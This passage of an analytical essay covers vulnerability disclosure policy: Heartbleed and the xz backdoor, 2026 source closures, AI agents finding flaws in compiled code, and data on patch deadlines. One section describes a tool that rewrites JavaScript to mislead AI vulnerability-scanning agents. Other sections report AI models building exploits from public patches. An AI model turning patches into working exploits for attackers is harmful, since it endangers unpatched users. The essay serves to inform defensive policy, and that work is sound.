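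### Heartbleed, xz and some very old flaws

OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts connections to a large share of the world's websites. At the end of 2011 a contributor added a feature that lacked a length check, and the one person who reviewed it missed the mistake. The resulting flaw, Heartbleed, let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. It stayed in released versions for two years, until April 2014. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to Steve Marquess, who managed its finances.

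Heartbleed showed that important open code does not automatically get many readers. It is weaker evidence against the claim that readers help when they do read the code, since Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw while auditing it. But closing the source would not have kept the flaw hidden, because engineers at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it separately while improving a tool that tests programs from outside.

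Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping the overworked maintainer of xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include, and became a co-maintainer. In February 2024 Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key take over some Linux machines through their remote-login program. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long, traced the delay to xz and publicly reported the backdoor before it had reached most stable versions of Linux.

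Freund could trace the problem because he had the source code, but he first noticed it because of the delay. Tan had hidden the malicious code in what looked like test data and put the script that activated it only in the release packages, so people reading the code in the public repository would not have seen that script. Openness also gave Tan a way into the project, although a closed-source company can hire a malicious employee.

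AI systems have since found flaws that human readers missed for far longer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, one of the most thoroughly tested open-source projects. The model found the OpenBSD flaw in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Lbath and colleagues find that public records for 2026 contain several times more reports than before of severe flaws that had survived in widely used code for a decade or longer.

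So open source code had fewer reviewers than Raymond supposed, or they missed more bugs. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, notes that nearly 70% of websites run on PHP, which a small number of volunteers maintain in their free time. An AI system can now review a lot of code for a project like this, but attackers can use one too.

### The closures of 2026

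Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, closed its source in April 2026 after five years as open source. Bailey Pumfleet wrote in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why* that because AI can now scan a whole codebase, open source is like "giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". He added that each AI security scanner found different vulnerabilities, so the company could not be sure what was secure. He called closing the source an imperfect solution and hoped to reverse it one day.

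Cal.com still publishes a version for hobbyists, Cal.diy. Anderson wanted studies of code that had split into open and closed versions, and this looks like a chance to do one. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because Pumfleet says the company has rewritten major parts of its own version, including how users log in. Attackers can also still read any code the two versions share.

Discourse (2026), a company whose forum software runs more than 22,000 communities, replied that it would keep its code open. It argued that when a web service's code is closed, attackers can still study the service through the browser and other interfaces, but only the vendor's staff can examine the full code. One monthly release of Discourse included fixes for 50 security issues that the company had found with GPT-5.4. A full scan would cost about $2,000 at retail prices, or about $50 through a subscription.

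Those 50 fixes are weaker evidence for openness than they seem, because Discourse's own staff ran the scans, and Cal.com's staff can run the same scans on closed code. In the formula above, cheap AI raises *V*, the vendor's own searching, and a larger *V* favours closure. Discourse argues more convincingly that outsiders add to this work. It says hundreds of them have contributed security patches over 13 years.

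Discourse also suspected that Cal.com had commercial reasons, such as stopping competitors from copying its product. Bleasel (2026), in *The value of open source*, notes that Cal.diy lacks team and single sign-on features. He also describes how tldraw, which makes drawing software, suggested in February that it might hide its tests because somebody could use an AI agent to rebuild the product from them. Its founder later said this was mostly a joke. Cal.com may well have had both commercial and security motives, and a commercial motive would not make its security argument wrong.

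The largest closure was at NHS England, which runs the English health service. HSJ, a health-service trade journal, reported that researchers with access to Mythos had told NHS England that the tool could expose flaws in open-source software used across the service. *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (Digital Health News, 2026) reported that new guidance required staff to make all source code "private by default" from 11 May. One of the researchers who had found the flaws said that making the code private would not improve security. According to *Open by Default After AI* (2026), an OpenSSF guest post by two critics of the decision, counts of the closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to over 850 by mid-May, and independent researchers had already archived the code.

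Three days after the NHS deadline, the UK's Government Digital Service told public bodies to keep publishing their code. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* (2026), accepts that source code helps attackers and that AI may make it more useful to them, but calls the advantage "usually incremental" compared with how quickly a team fixes its flaws. It does not measure that advantage. Under the guidance, a team may close code if it can describe a specific attacker and a realistic path to harm, and if it reviews the decision periodically.

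NHS England kept its policy. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026), written for a group that campaigns for free software, estimates that NHS bodies had withdrawn about a third of their repositories by November. Meanwhile, the housing ministry open-sourced its system for managing data on Ukrainian refugees' hosts and homes (Stevens, 2026, *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data’s code to open source*).

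*Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the security firm ControlPlane had used Claude models that autumn to examine 349 codebases and found problems in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate had left a working login credential public for 18 months. Both sides of the debate can cite the scan, because the open code that let an honest outsider find the credential would have let anyone else find it too. The worst of this harm came from publishing a credential, which no advocate of open design recommends.

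### Flaws in compiled programs

Whether keeping source code closed improves security depends largely on λ, the factor by which it slows attackers. If AI can read compiled code almost as well as source code, λ is close to 1 for software that customers install, and a vendor gains little security by hiding the source.

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 Windows components without the source code. The components had 379 functions that outside programs could call, of which 64 were vulnerable. OpenAI's Codex found 61 of these and Anthropic's Claude Code found 49. The researchers' own agent, which had better tools for navigating compiled code, found all 64, while the best conventional analyser found at most 35. In all, the project found 39 zero-days and earned $203,000 in rewards from Microsoft.

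These scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability. Lee and colleagues compiled the list of 64 flaws from the agents' findings and other researchers' reports, so it omits any flaw that everyone missed. They also took each agent's best result from three runs and looked for only one family of flaws. The agents had the debugging symbols that Microsoft publishes, which reveal function names, but many vendors don't publish such symbols. The researchers didn't run the agents on the same programs with source code, so the experiment doesn't give a value for λ.

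Agents did worse at finding deliberate backdoors. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, February 2026) reported that the best model succeeded in 49% of tasks. Such tests can overstate a model's ability when it recognises a program whose source it has already read. To avoid this, DAPLab's *SRE-Bench* uses 19 private programs that experts wrote from scratch.

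None of these tests covers Cal.com's situation very well. A web service keeps most of its code on its own servers, so an attacker has no compiled copy of that code to analyse. The attacker can only study the part that runs in the browser and send requests to the rest. λ is probably higher for a web service than for Windows.

Vendors can also try to raise λ. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu et al., 2026) describes a tool that rewrites a program before release to mislead AI agents without changing what the program does. For example, the tool may add a step that appears to make dangerous input safe but has no effect. In tests on 40 real applications, four agents found 52 to 61% fewer flaws after the rewriting. Claude Code had found every flaw in the original programs and still found 45% of them afterwards.

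This kind of obscurity unusually favours the vendor, whose staff can keep scanning the original while attackers get the misleading version. But Tian and colleagues tested off-the-shelf agents, and attackers who know about the method may build agents that it does not mislead. The rewriting also hinders honest researchers outside the company, and it does not protect the code if attackers already have a copy of the original source.

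## Full disclosure, secrecy and the deadline between them

Anyone who finds a flaw in a program, open or closed, has to decide when to tell the public. They can publish at once, wait until the vendor is ready, or wait until a fixed date. The fixed date has become the usual choice. It depends on the claim that vendors fix flaws faster when they expect publication, which people argued over for years before anyone measured it.

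### Bugtraq against CERT

In the early 1990s, people who found flaws commonly reported them to CERT, now CERT/CC, which passed each report to the affected vendors and published nothing until they had a fix. Administrators complained about this on Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing vulnerabilities in detail. Littlefield (1994) wrote there, in *Re: Security through obscurity, etc.*, that outsiders never heard "a peep" about a bug until an intruder had used it against their site or CERT announced a fix months or years later. He preferred 8lgm, a group that gave vendors an "incentive" by publishing its findings in full. Each announcement set off a scramble to disable the faulty program or work around it, but at least he knew his systems were vulnerable.

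Littlefield wanted publication both to pressure vendors and to warn users. These benefits are separate, because a warning helps an administrator even if the vendor never responds, and it may not need to include an exploit.

By 2000 the pressure of disclosure seemed to be working on large vendors. Weld Pond, a pseudonymous researcher from the hacker group L0pht, wrote in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* that Microsoft and Lotus had recently taken only two weeks to fix the flaws he reported. L0pht was known for publishing flaws, and researchers who did not intend to publish told him that vendors treated them very differently. This comparison is an early, informal test of whether the threat of publication makes vendors act, though L0pht's fame may also explain the quick fixes.

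He was replying to Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, who had attacked full disclosure that summer in a keynote at the Black Hat security conference. Many in the audience regularly published flaws. In a later set of slides, *Script Kiddiez Suck*, Ranum recalled that most of his message had been lost because of its intensity and the venue, and he concluded that people resist an argument that would spoil their fun.

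Weld Pond agreed with Ranum that silence would mean fewer attacks by "script kiddies", who run exploits that other people have written. But he thought the remaining attackers would be those able to find flaws themselves or buy them, and that what they knew would stay useful for many months. He also thought publication couldn't make developers learn from old mistakes, which kept recurring in new products, or make users install patches.

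### "Information anarchy"

Microsoft made its case against publishing exploits in October 2001, after a year in which worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, had caused billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who managed the company's Security Response Center, blamed security researchers in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) for giving the worms' authors "blueprints". He named five worms and said that each exploited a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some worms reused the published code and file names.

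Culp did not think that publishing exploits helped administrators, who can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publishing exploits had not made users act either. Vendors had released some of the patches up to a year before the worms, but few people had installed them. He also warned that if openness about flaws led to attacks, vendors would look for other ways to protect their customers.

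He wanted finders to report a flaw privately and wait for the patch. They would then publish which products had the flaw, how much damage it could do and how to protect against it, but keep the exploit secret.

The reused file names are good evidence that the worms' authors copied published work, but the year-old patches weaken Culp's argument, because anyone could have studied them to find the flaws. Withholding exploits would have made the authors work harder, but it wouldn't have protected unpatched machines from a skilled attacker for long. Culp himself hoped for little more, writing that "we can at least raise the bar". eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* remarked that Microsoft had a response center but no "prevention center", and accused the company's security team of refusing to admit its faults.

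A security columnist at InfoWorld had once regarded anyone who opposed full disclosure as an enemy, but he gradually came to a view close to Culp's. He still believed that publication made vendors work faster, but the scale of the attacks that followed changed his mind. Before publication, he estimated, fewer than a dozen people exploit a flaw, and they have to work carefully to avoid discovery. Afterwards anybody can exploit it, and a worm might reach every vulnerable machine on the internet within three days. Much of the argument depends on the figure of a dozen, which he admitted was purely a guess.

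### Publication as a threat

In 2007 *CSO* magazine asked Ranum and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier to argue the question again. In *The Vulnerability Disclosure Game*, Ranum (2007) asked whether anyone could say that security had improved after more than a decade of disclosure. The rate of new vulnerabilities looked to him like "pretty much a constant". He thought disclosure had mainly produced free publicity for security companies and a grey market in exploits.

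A constant rate could mean either that software had not improved or that it had improved but more people were searching it for flaws. Ranum also conceded that Microsoft, Oracle and others had spent huge sums on security, as advocates of disclosure had wanted. Pat Cahalan, a reader of Schneier's blog, reasonably argued that disclosure had not made companies write secure software in the first place, but had forced them to fix individual flaws.

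Schneier, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, called publishing the details of flaws "a damned good idea" on economic grounds. A flaw hurts a vendor's customers much more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and fixes it only when the publicity gets bad enough. By his account, researchers first sent details to vendors, who ignored them. When researchers then announced flaws without giving details, vendors called the flaws "theoretical". Vendors began to fix flaws only when researchers published everything.

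Private reporting became practical after that, because the threat of publication was almost as effective as publication. But he wrote that private reporting remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat".

Ben Liddicott, one of Schneier's readers, objected that a customer's losses do reach the vendor, because customers will pay less for software that gets them attacked. That would be right if customers could tell which software was secure, but Anderson and Moore pointed out that most of them can't. Another reader, nedu, thought the policy would undermine itself. Once private reporting became normal and people called it "responsible", judges would see anyone who published as irresponsible, and vendors would have less to fear.

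A fixed deadline partly answers nedu's objection, because the finder applies the same announced rule to every vendor instead of threatening a particular one. CERT/CC adopted such a rule in October 2000, when it began publishing most vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including other companies'. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019, since updated). The team now gives vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor meets that deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes the details unless the vendor commits to releasing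 one within the next 14 days.

The team also publishes when a vendor refuses to fix something. If the vendor says that a report doesn't describe a real vulnerability, the team treats it as an ordinary bug, which anybody may discuss. A vendor therefore cannot delay publication by denying the problem. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors.

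The team handled 1,927 flaws under these rules between February 2015, when the 14-day extension began, and July 2025. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (85%) within 90 days and 238 (12%) during the extension. The team published the other 60 (3%) with no patch available. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

This record is impressive, but the only comparison is with the team's memory of earlier years. Google's size and reputation may also have helped. The team acknowledges that some vendors dealt with its reports at the expense of reports that had no deadline, so some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported. Google Project Zero argues that all finders should set deadlines, so that vendors have to rank reports by the harm each flaw could do. That would remove the unfairness, but vendors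 would still have the same number of engineers to fix the flaws.

### Announcing that a report exists

A vendor can meet its deadline and still leave users exposed for months. For example, a chip maker may fix the software that controls its chip and send the fix to phone makers, which each have to add it to their own updates. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, called this delay the "upstream patch gap". The deadline puts pressure on the chip maker, but the phone makers might not know that a fix is on its way.

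In July 2025 Google's Project Zero therefore began a trial. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. It wants the announcement to prompt phone makers to ask the chip maker about the fix. It generally refuses to share full details privately with affected companies because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. Its *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports in November 2026, including one sent to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

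Willis did not expect the notices to help attackers, and described the policy as "an alert, not a blueprint". This is plausible for large products, since everybody already assumes that Android or Windows has flaws. In *Project Zero – Policy and Disclosure* (2025), a commenter on the forum Hacker News worried about small open-source projects. A stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could be security fixes. An attacker who knows that a report exists could identify the fix as soon as it appears in the public code, and build an exploit before users have the update.

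Project Zero's policy supports this objection, because the team considers a public source-code patch usually equivalent to disclosure. Attackers already watch the most prominent projects, so the notice probably adds the most risk for obscure ones. Schneier (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the trial in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, although he had argued for openness for years.

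### Do vendors fix published flaws sooner?

The best-known measurement is by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* combined CERT/CC's records of when it had told vendors about a flaw with records from SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. The combined records made it possible to compare vendors working on a secret flaw with vendors whose flaw was already public.

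They used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate the chance that a vendor would release a patch on a given day if it had not already done so. A doctor might use the same method to estimate a patient's chance of dying on a given day. The method can include flaws still unpatched when the study ended, which a simple average of patch times would leave out. They also adjusted for the severity of the flaw and the type of vendor.

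Publication raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137% and estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. For a vendor that has the same small chance of releasing a patch each day and takes 200 days on average, a 137% increase in that chance would cut the average to about 84 days.

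This is decent evidence that publication makes vendors patch faster, but nobody assigned flaws to secrecy or publication at random. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the data the researchers had released for 2001 to 2003 and found instead that published flaws stayed unpatched for longer, possibly because finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors dealt with those first.

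The Shape of Code then fitted a model that adjusts for severity, and concluded that private reports took 35% longer to patch. This seems to be a misreading, because a positive coefficient in this kind of model means that patches come sooner, and the coefficient for private reports is positive on average. The coefficient for open-source vendors is also positive, and Arora and colleagues likewise found those vendors to be faster. Read in the usual way, the model estimates that private reports led to patches sooner in 2001 and 2002 and later in 2003. It explains little of the variation, so it doesn't refute the 2010 result. But the size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, depends on how researchers adjust for which flaws people choose to publish.

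The data also come from a time when many vendors had no routine for handling reports. Weld Pond's two-week fixes were newsworthy in 2000. A company that now releases patches every month may respond less to publication because it is already working on fixes, but neither study can show whether this is true.

### How long fixes take now

Lbath and colleagues provide more recent figures in a two-part survey. For the first part, AI agents collected more than 50,000 sources on what AI systems had achieved in finding, confirming and patching vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers checked the resulting 128 entries. For the second, the team gathered 503 statements by AI companies, maintainers, government agencies and others about how AI would change software security. They reduced these to seven predictions and compared each with public records, including 304,028 CVE entries published since 2018,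 databases of public exploits, Chrome's bug tracker and Zero Day Initiative notices.

The comparison can show when something changed but usually not why, because few records list the tool that found a flaw. It also includes no vendors working without a deadline, so it cannot directly test whether deadlines help.

The Zero Day Initiative sets a deadline of 120 days, and its yearly medians are 96 to 119 days, as one would expect if vendors plan their work around the deadline. Project Zero allows 90 days and gets most of its fixes within that time. The two programmes report different flaws to different vendors, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a shorter deadline produces faster fixes.

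The median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so a vendor that never fixes anything does not raise it. It rose to 148 days in the latest period, six weeks in the autumn of 2026. This is the highest in the series and the first sign that vendors may be falling behind, but the figure is based on only 28 flaws. Chrome has been getting faster. Its median for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020 to 2023 to 44 in 2025, and in 2026 it took 16 to 26 days on reports that credited an AI system.

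The time taken to fix flaws matters less if most are never fixed, and the share that gets fixed differs enormously between programmes. In the table, Big Sleep is Google's AI system for finding flaws, and syzbot automatically tests the Linux kernel.

| Programme | Flaws reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
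| syzbot, 2019 to 2023, fixed within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes near the top send a few carefully chosen reports, while the others send reports in bulk. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in the validity, severity and age of what they report, and that the newest reports have had little time to get a fix. Even so, the low shares suggest that pressure has limits. Schneier's argument was about companies that could fix their flaws but preferred not to spend the money. A volunteer with hundreds of reports may want to fix every flaw but lack the time, and a threat to publish doesn't give her more time.

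A faster fix is not always better, either. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw.

### What a deadline costs

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled disclosure deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a coordinator such as CERT/CC first chooses how long to keep a flaw secret. The vendor then chooses when to release the patch, knowing the deadline. Users lose something every day until the patch arrives, and more per day once the flaw is public.

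In a simplified version, users lose *s* per day while the flaw is secret, because some attackers may have found it for themselves, and *p* per day while it is public and unpatched. Their total loss is

*L* = *s* × (days secret) + *p* × (days public without a patch).

The vendor saves money by working slowly, and it bears only a fraction *r* of its users' losses, through lost sales and damage to its reputation. While the flaw is secret, the vendor delays as long as another day saves it more than *rs*. Delay stops being worthwhile for everyone together when another day saves less than *s*. Since *r* is less than 1, the vendor waits too long. Publication raises the vendor's cost of another day from *rs* to *rp*.

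Suppose that *s* is 1, *p* is 20, *r* is one tenth, and a day's delay saves the vendor 0.5. The delay is wasteful because users lose 1, more than the vendor saves. But the vendor loses only 0.1 a day while the flaw is secret, so it waits. After publication it would lose 2 a day, so it has a good reason to finish by the deadline. In the full model, too, vendors sometimes release the patch exactly at the deadline, which fits the Zero Day Initiative's figures fairly well.

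A very short deadline has the opposite problem, because users incur a loss of *p* for every day the vendor needs beyond it. The best deadline therefore usually lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy.

The following example uses invented numbers to compare the three policies. Under secrecy, the vendor takes 200 days to fix the flaw. With a 90-day deadline, it finishes on day 90 nine times out of ten and 30 days late the tenth time. After immediate publication, it finishes in 30 days. A public, unpatched flaw always does users 20 units of harm a day.

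| Policy | Days secret | Days public without a patch | Total if a secret flaw costs 1 a day | Total if a secret flaw costs 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy until the fix | 200 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 90-day deadline | 90 | 3 on average | 150 | 960 |
| Immediate publication | 0 | 30 | 600 | 600 |

When few attackers know the secret, the deadline does the least harm and immediate publication does by far the most. When many know it, immediate publication does the least harm and secrecy does by far the most. With these numbers, the deadline is the best policy as long as a secret flaw does between about 0.55 and 6 units of harm a day. Secrecy is better below that range, and immediate publication is better above it. The InfoWorld columnist and Weld Pond can be read as disagreeing about how much daily harm a secret flaw does. The columnist thought a handful of careful intruders did little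 harm, while Weld Pond thought they did the worst of it.

The ranking also depends on how vendors behave. If the vendor would have fixed the secret flaw in 100 days without a deadline, secrecy would do better than the deadline in the first case, with a total of 100 against 150. The illustration also favors full disclosure by assuming that publication cuts the time to a fix from 200 days to 30. If publication cut it only to about 84 days, as the 2006 estimate would imply, the total for immediate publication would be nearly 1,700, and the deadline would have the lowest total in both columns. The case for publishing at once therefore depends on vendors responding much more strongly than Arora and colleagues found, or on users being able to protect themselves without a patch.

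Google Project Zero disputes the size of *p*. The team argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws hardly changes what attackers can do, because a report usually covers only one of several flaws that a real attack would need. Anyone able to supply the others could probably have attacked without the report. If this is right, users lose much less than 20 a day after a missed deadline. But publication then adds little to the vendor's share of those losses, so the deadline must work mainly by embarrassing the vendor, which is closer to Schneier's explanation than to the model's.

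Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, name three conditions under which a 90-day deadline works. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it independently, and users must have time to update before anyone can turn the patch into an exploit. Landolt and colleagues argue that AI now makes all three harder to meet. The first two conditions determine the daily losses from a secret flaw. The third concerns losses after the patch is released, which the illustration leaves out by assuming that everyone installs the patch at once.

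If each day of secrecy does more harm, a coordinator can shorten the deadline instead of publishing immediately. Google, for example, gives the vendor seven days when it knows that attackers are using a flaw.

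## What attackers gain from publication

Coordinators set disclosure deadlines instead of publishing every flaw immediately because they expect publication to help attackers. How much it helps depends on what is published. Attackers learn from a notice that a flaw exists and from a patch where it is. If a working exploit is published, they don't have to work out how to use the flaw.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

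*Before We Knew It* (2012), the study that produced the 312-day average for zero-day attacks, also reported that the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 once the flaws became public. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş conducted the study at the antivirus company Symantec, using records of which files had arrived on customers' computers and when. They took malicious files known to exploit particular flaws and searched the records for each file's first appearance.

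The increase is so large that publication probably brings in many new attackers, but the increase has other possible causes. Antivirus companies write detection rules after a flaw becomes public, so they notice more of the later attacks. Growth in attacks can also cause the disclosure, because an attack is more likely to be noticed once it is widely used. And most of the zero-day attacks had reached few computers, so even a modest campaign afterwards would look like an enormous increase.

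A before-and-after comparison also cannot show what would have happened if the flaw had stayed secret for another three months. Attacks might have risen just as much, but later.

In *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2011), Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra compared flaws that finders had published immediately with other flaws, a comparison closer to the choice a finder faces. They analysed intrusion alerts from 960 clients of an American security company and modelled attacks as spreading from client to client, much as a new product spreads through a market. This let them estimate separately when attacks began, how many clients the attacks eventually reached and how many attempts there were.

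With immediate disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached slightly more clients, but the total number of attempts fell slightly. Perhaps owners who heard of a flaw early defended themselves early, and attackers lost interest. The result is less certain than one from an experiment, since the flaws that finders publish immediately may differ in kind from the others. Intrusion alerts also record attempts, not break-ins, and companies that pay for monitoring are probably better defended than most.

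Together, the two studies suggest that attacks increase when a flaw becomes public, but that publishing sooner affects when attacks happen more than how many occur. Neither study separates the effect of announcing a flaw from the effect of releasing a patch or an exploit.

### Notices and clues

A bare notice that a flaw exists gives an attacker the least information, but it can still help someone decide where to look. In August 2026, the security team of the PHP Foundation, which supports development of the PHP language, warned in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* that vague teasers "invite people to go looking". It advised projects to announce the date of a coming security release but never the component, the symptom or the affected versions.

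Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that small public clues are now enough to defeat an embargo. Embargoes used to survive some leaks because an expert needed days or weeks to follow up a hint, and few would bother. AI systems make following up a hint cheap. As an invented example, suppose an AI search costs $10 a file. Searching a whole program of 1,000 files would cost $10,000, but if a rumour identified the affected component, and it had only 20 files, the search would cost $200, which many more people can afford.

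A published hint about a vulnerability helps attackers most while searching the whole program still takes a lot of effort. If a full search takes little effort, attackers will do it without a hint, so the hint adds less. But it still gives them a reason to keep searching when their first few attempts fail.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw

A patch has to change the faulty part of a program, so anyone who has both versions can compare them to see what changed. Suppose a new version of the hospitals' mail server refuses messages over a certain length. A reader can infer that the old version accepted longer messages and probably mishandled them, even if the vendor describes the update only as "security improvements".

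Without the source code, attackers can still compare the compiled program before and after a patch, though this is harder. A vendor can mix the fix with unrelated changes to give attackers more to read. But it can't protect customers without giving them the fix, and attackers can be customers too. Releasing a patch therefore discloses the flaw, even if the vendor never describes it.

Culp's proposal to publish the patch but keep the exploit secret depended on exploits being hard to build from patches. In 2026 researchers demonstrated that AI models could do much of that work, which weakens the case for his proposal. Lbath and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview, starting from public patches, wrote exploits for browser engines within hours. In another test, by the research group Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks against six releases of Firefox,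 using only what was public when each came out.

Users cannot install patches as fast as attackers can write exploits. Lbath and colleagues cite measurements in which silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, and manual updates took 41 days. They also cite a Verizon report which found that in 2025 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. If an exploit takes hours and an update takes weeks, the most dangerous period for many users begins when the patch is released.

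### What a working exploit adds

Even so, a demonstration by a well-funded laboratory doesn't give every criminal an exploit. Two recent flaws give a rough idea of how much a public exploit helps attackers.

The first, React2Shell, affected a widely used tool for building websites. CJ Moses of Amazon reported that groups linked to China tried to exploit it within hours of its disclosure in December 2025. CrowdSec, a company that pools attack data from its customers, reported in *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) that the number of internet addresses sending attacks grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth.

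The second, PHP2Shell, is a pair of PHP flaws that became public in October 2026 and let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. Attackers could study a patch and download plenty of supposed exploits, but in the first five days CrowdSec found no public exploit that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. The number of new addresses sending attacks fell from 612 on the second day to about 130 a day over the following weekend.

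Some people had reliable exploits but chose not to publish them, which may have prevented many attacks. This is the best recent evidence for Culp's view that withholding exploits helps. But the comparison involves only two flaws, and PHP2Shell was harder to exploit to begin with.

### Are attacks coming sooner?

Lbath and colleagues found no sign in the US agency's catalogue of exploited flaws that attacks now follow publication more quickly, as would be expected if AI lets attackers turn patches into exploits within hours. Since 2022, the median gap between a flaw's record and its listing in the catalogue has been 2 to 5 days, and 24 to 30% of the flaws were listed by the day of their record. Neither measure has shown a trend over that period.

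Public exploit code has not been appearing sooner either. It appeared a median of 5 days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025.

Figures from Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, seem to contradict this. For 2018 and 2019, Mandiant reported that attackers took an average of 63 days after a patch to begin exploiting the flaw. By 2023 its average was down to 5 days. For 2025 the estimate is −7 days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch came out.

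The two series measure different things:

| | Catalogue figures | Mandiant's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Publication of the CVE record | Release of the patch |
| Clock stops | Listing by the US agency | First observed attack |
| Summary | Median | Mean |
| Effect of a long zero-day attack | Counts as one early case | Can pull the whole figure below zero |

Suppose that attackers exploit ten flaws. They begin using nine of them three days after each is patched, but begin using the tenth 100 days before its patch. The mean time to exploit is (9 × 3 − 100) / 10, or about −7 days, while the median is 3 days. A few long zero-day campaigns could therefore produce Mandiant's latest figure even if most attackers were no faster than before at building exploits from patches. The figure does show that attacks before a patch matter a great deal.

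AI also can't explain most of the decline in Mandiant's average, which had already fallen to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

The agency adds a flaw to the catalogue only after it has reliable evidence of an attack, so the listing date depends partly on how fast the agency works. If attackers cut their time from two days to two hours, the listing might still appear on day three. The comparison leaves out flaws that the agency listed more than 90 days after their records were published, and for 2026 it covers only records published up to mid-July. It is good evidence against a large slowdown or speed-up by that summer, but provides little evidence about the autumn.

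Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of a trend. Defenders may have coped with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the catalogue records. They say the data cannot distinguish between the two.

### PHP2Shell, day by day

PHP's developers had known about one of the two PHP2Shell flaws since a security audit in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). At the time, nobody knew how to use it to run code. Every proposed fix risked breaking other software or slowing PHP down, so the work repeatedly stalled.

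On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws after using AI to develop working exploits for them. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits also found the flaws. The developers then made the fix their top priority and released it 71 days after Calif's report, well within the usual 90 days, but the embargo failed in its last few days.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What attackers could learn from it |
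|---|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports the flaws privately | Nothing, unless somebody leaked the report |
| 17 October | Somebody tries an exploit against an Amazon decoy | Nothing new, but this person already knew something |
| 19 October | Rumours appear on social media | That PHP probably had a serious unpatched flaw |
| 20 October | Details and a demonstration exploit leak | Where to look, and that an attack was possible |
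| 21 October, early | One distributor ships the fix ahead of everyone else | The fix itself, in compiled form |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP releases its patches | The exact changes to the source code |
| 22 October | Scanning by new addresses reaches its peak | Which servers might still be vulnerable |
| 24 to 28 October | Researchers record successful attacks on decoys | That exploits could work outside a laboratory |

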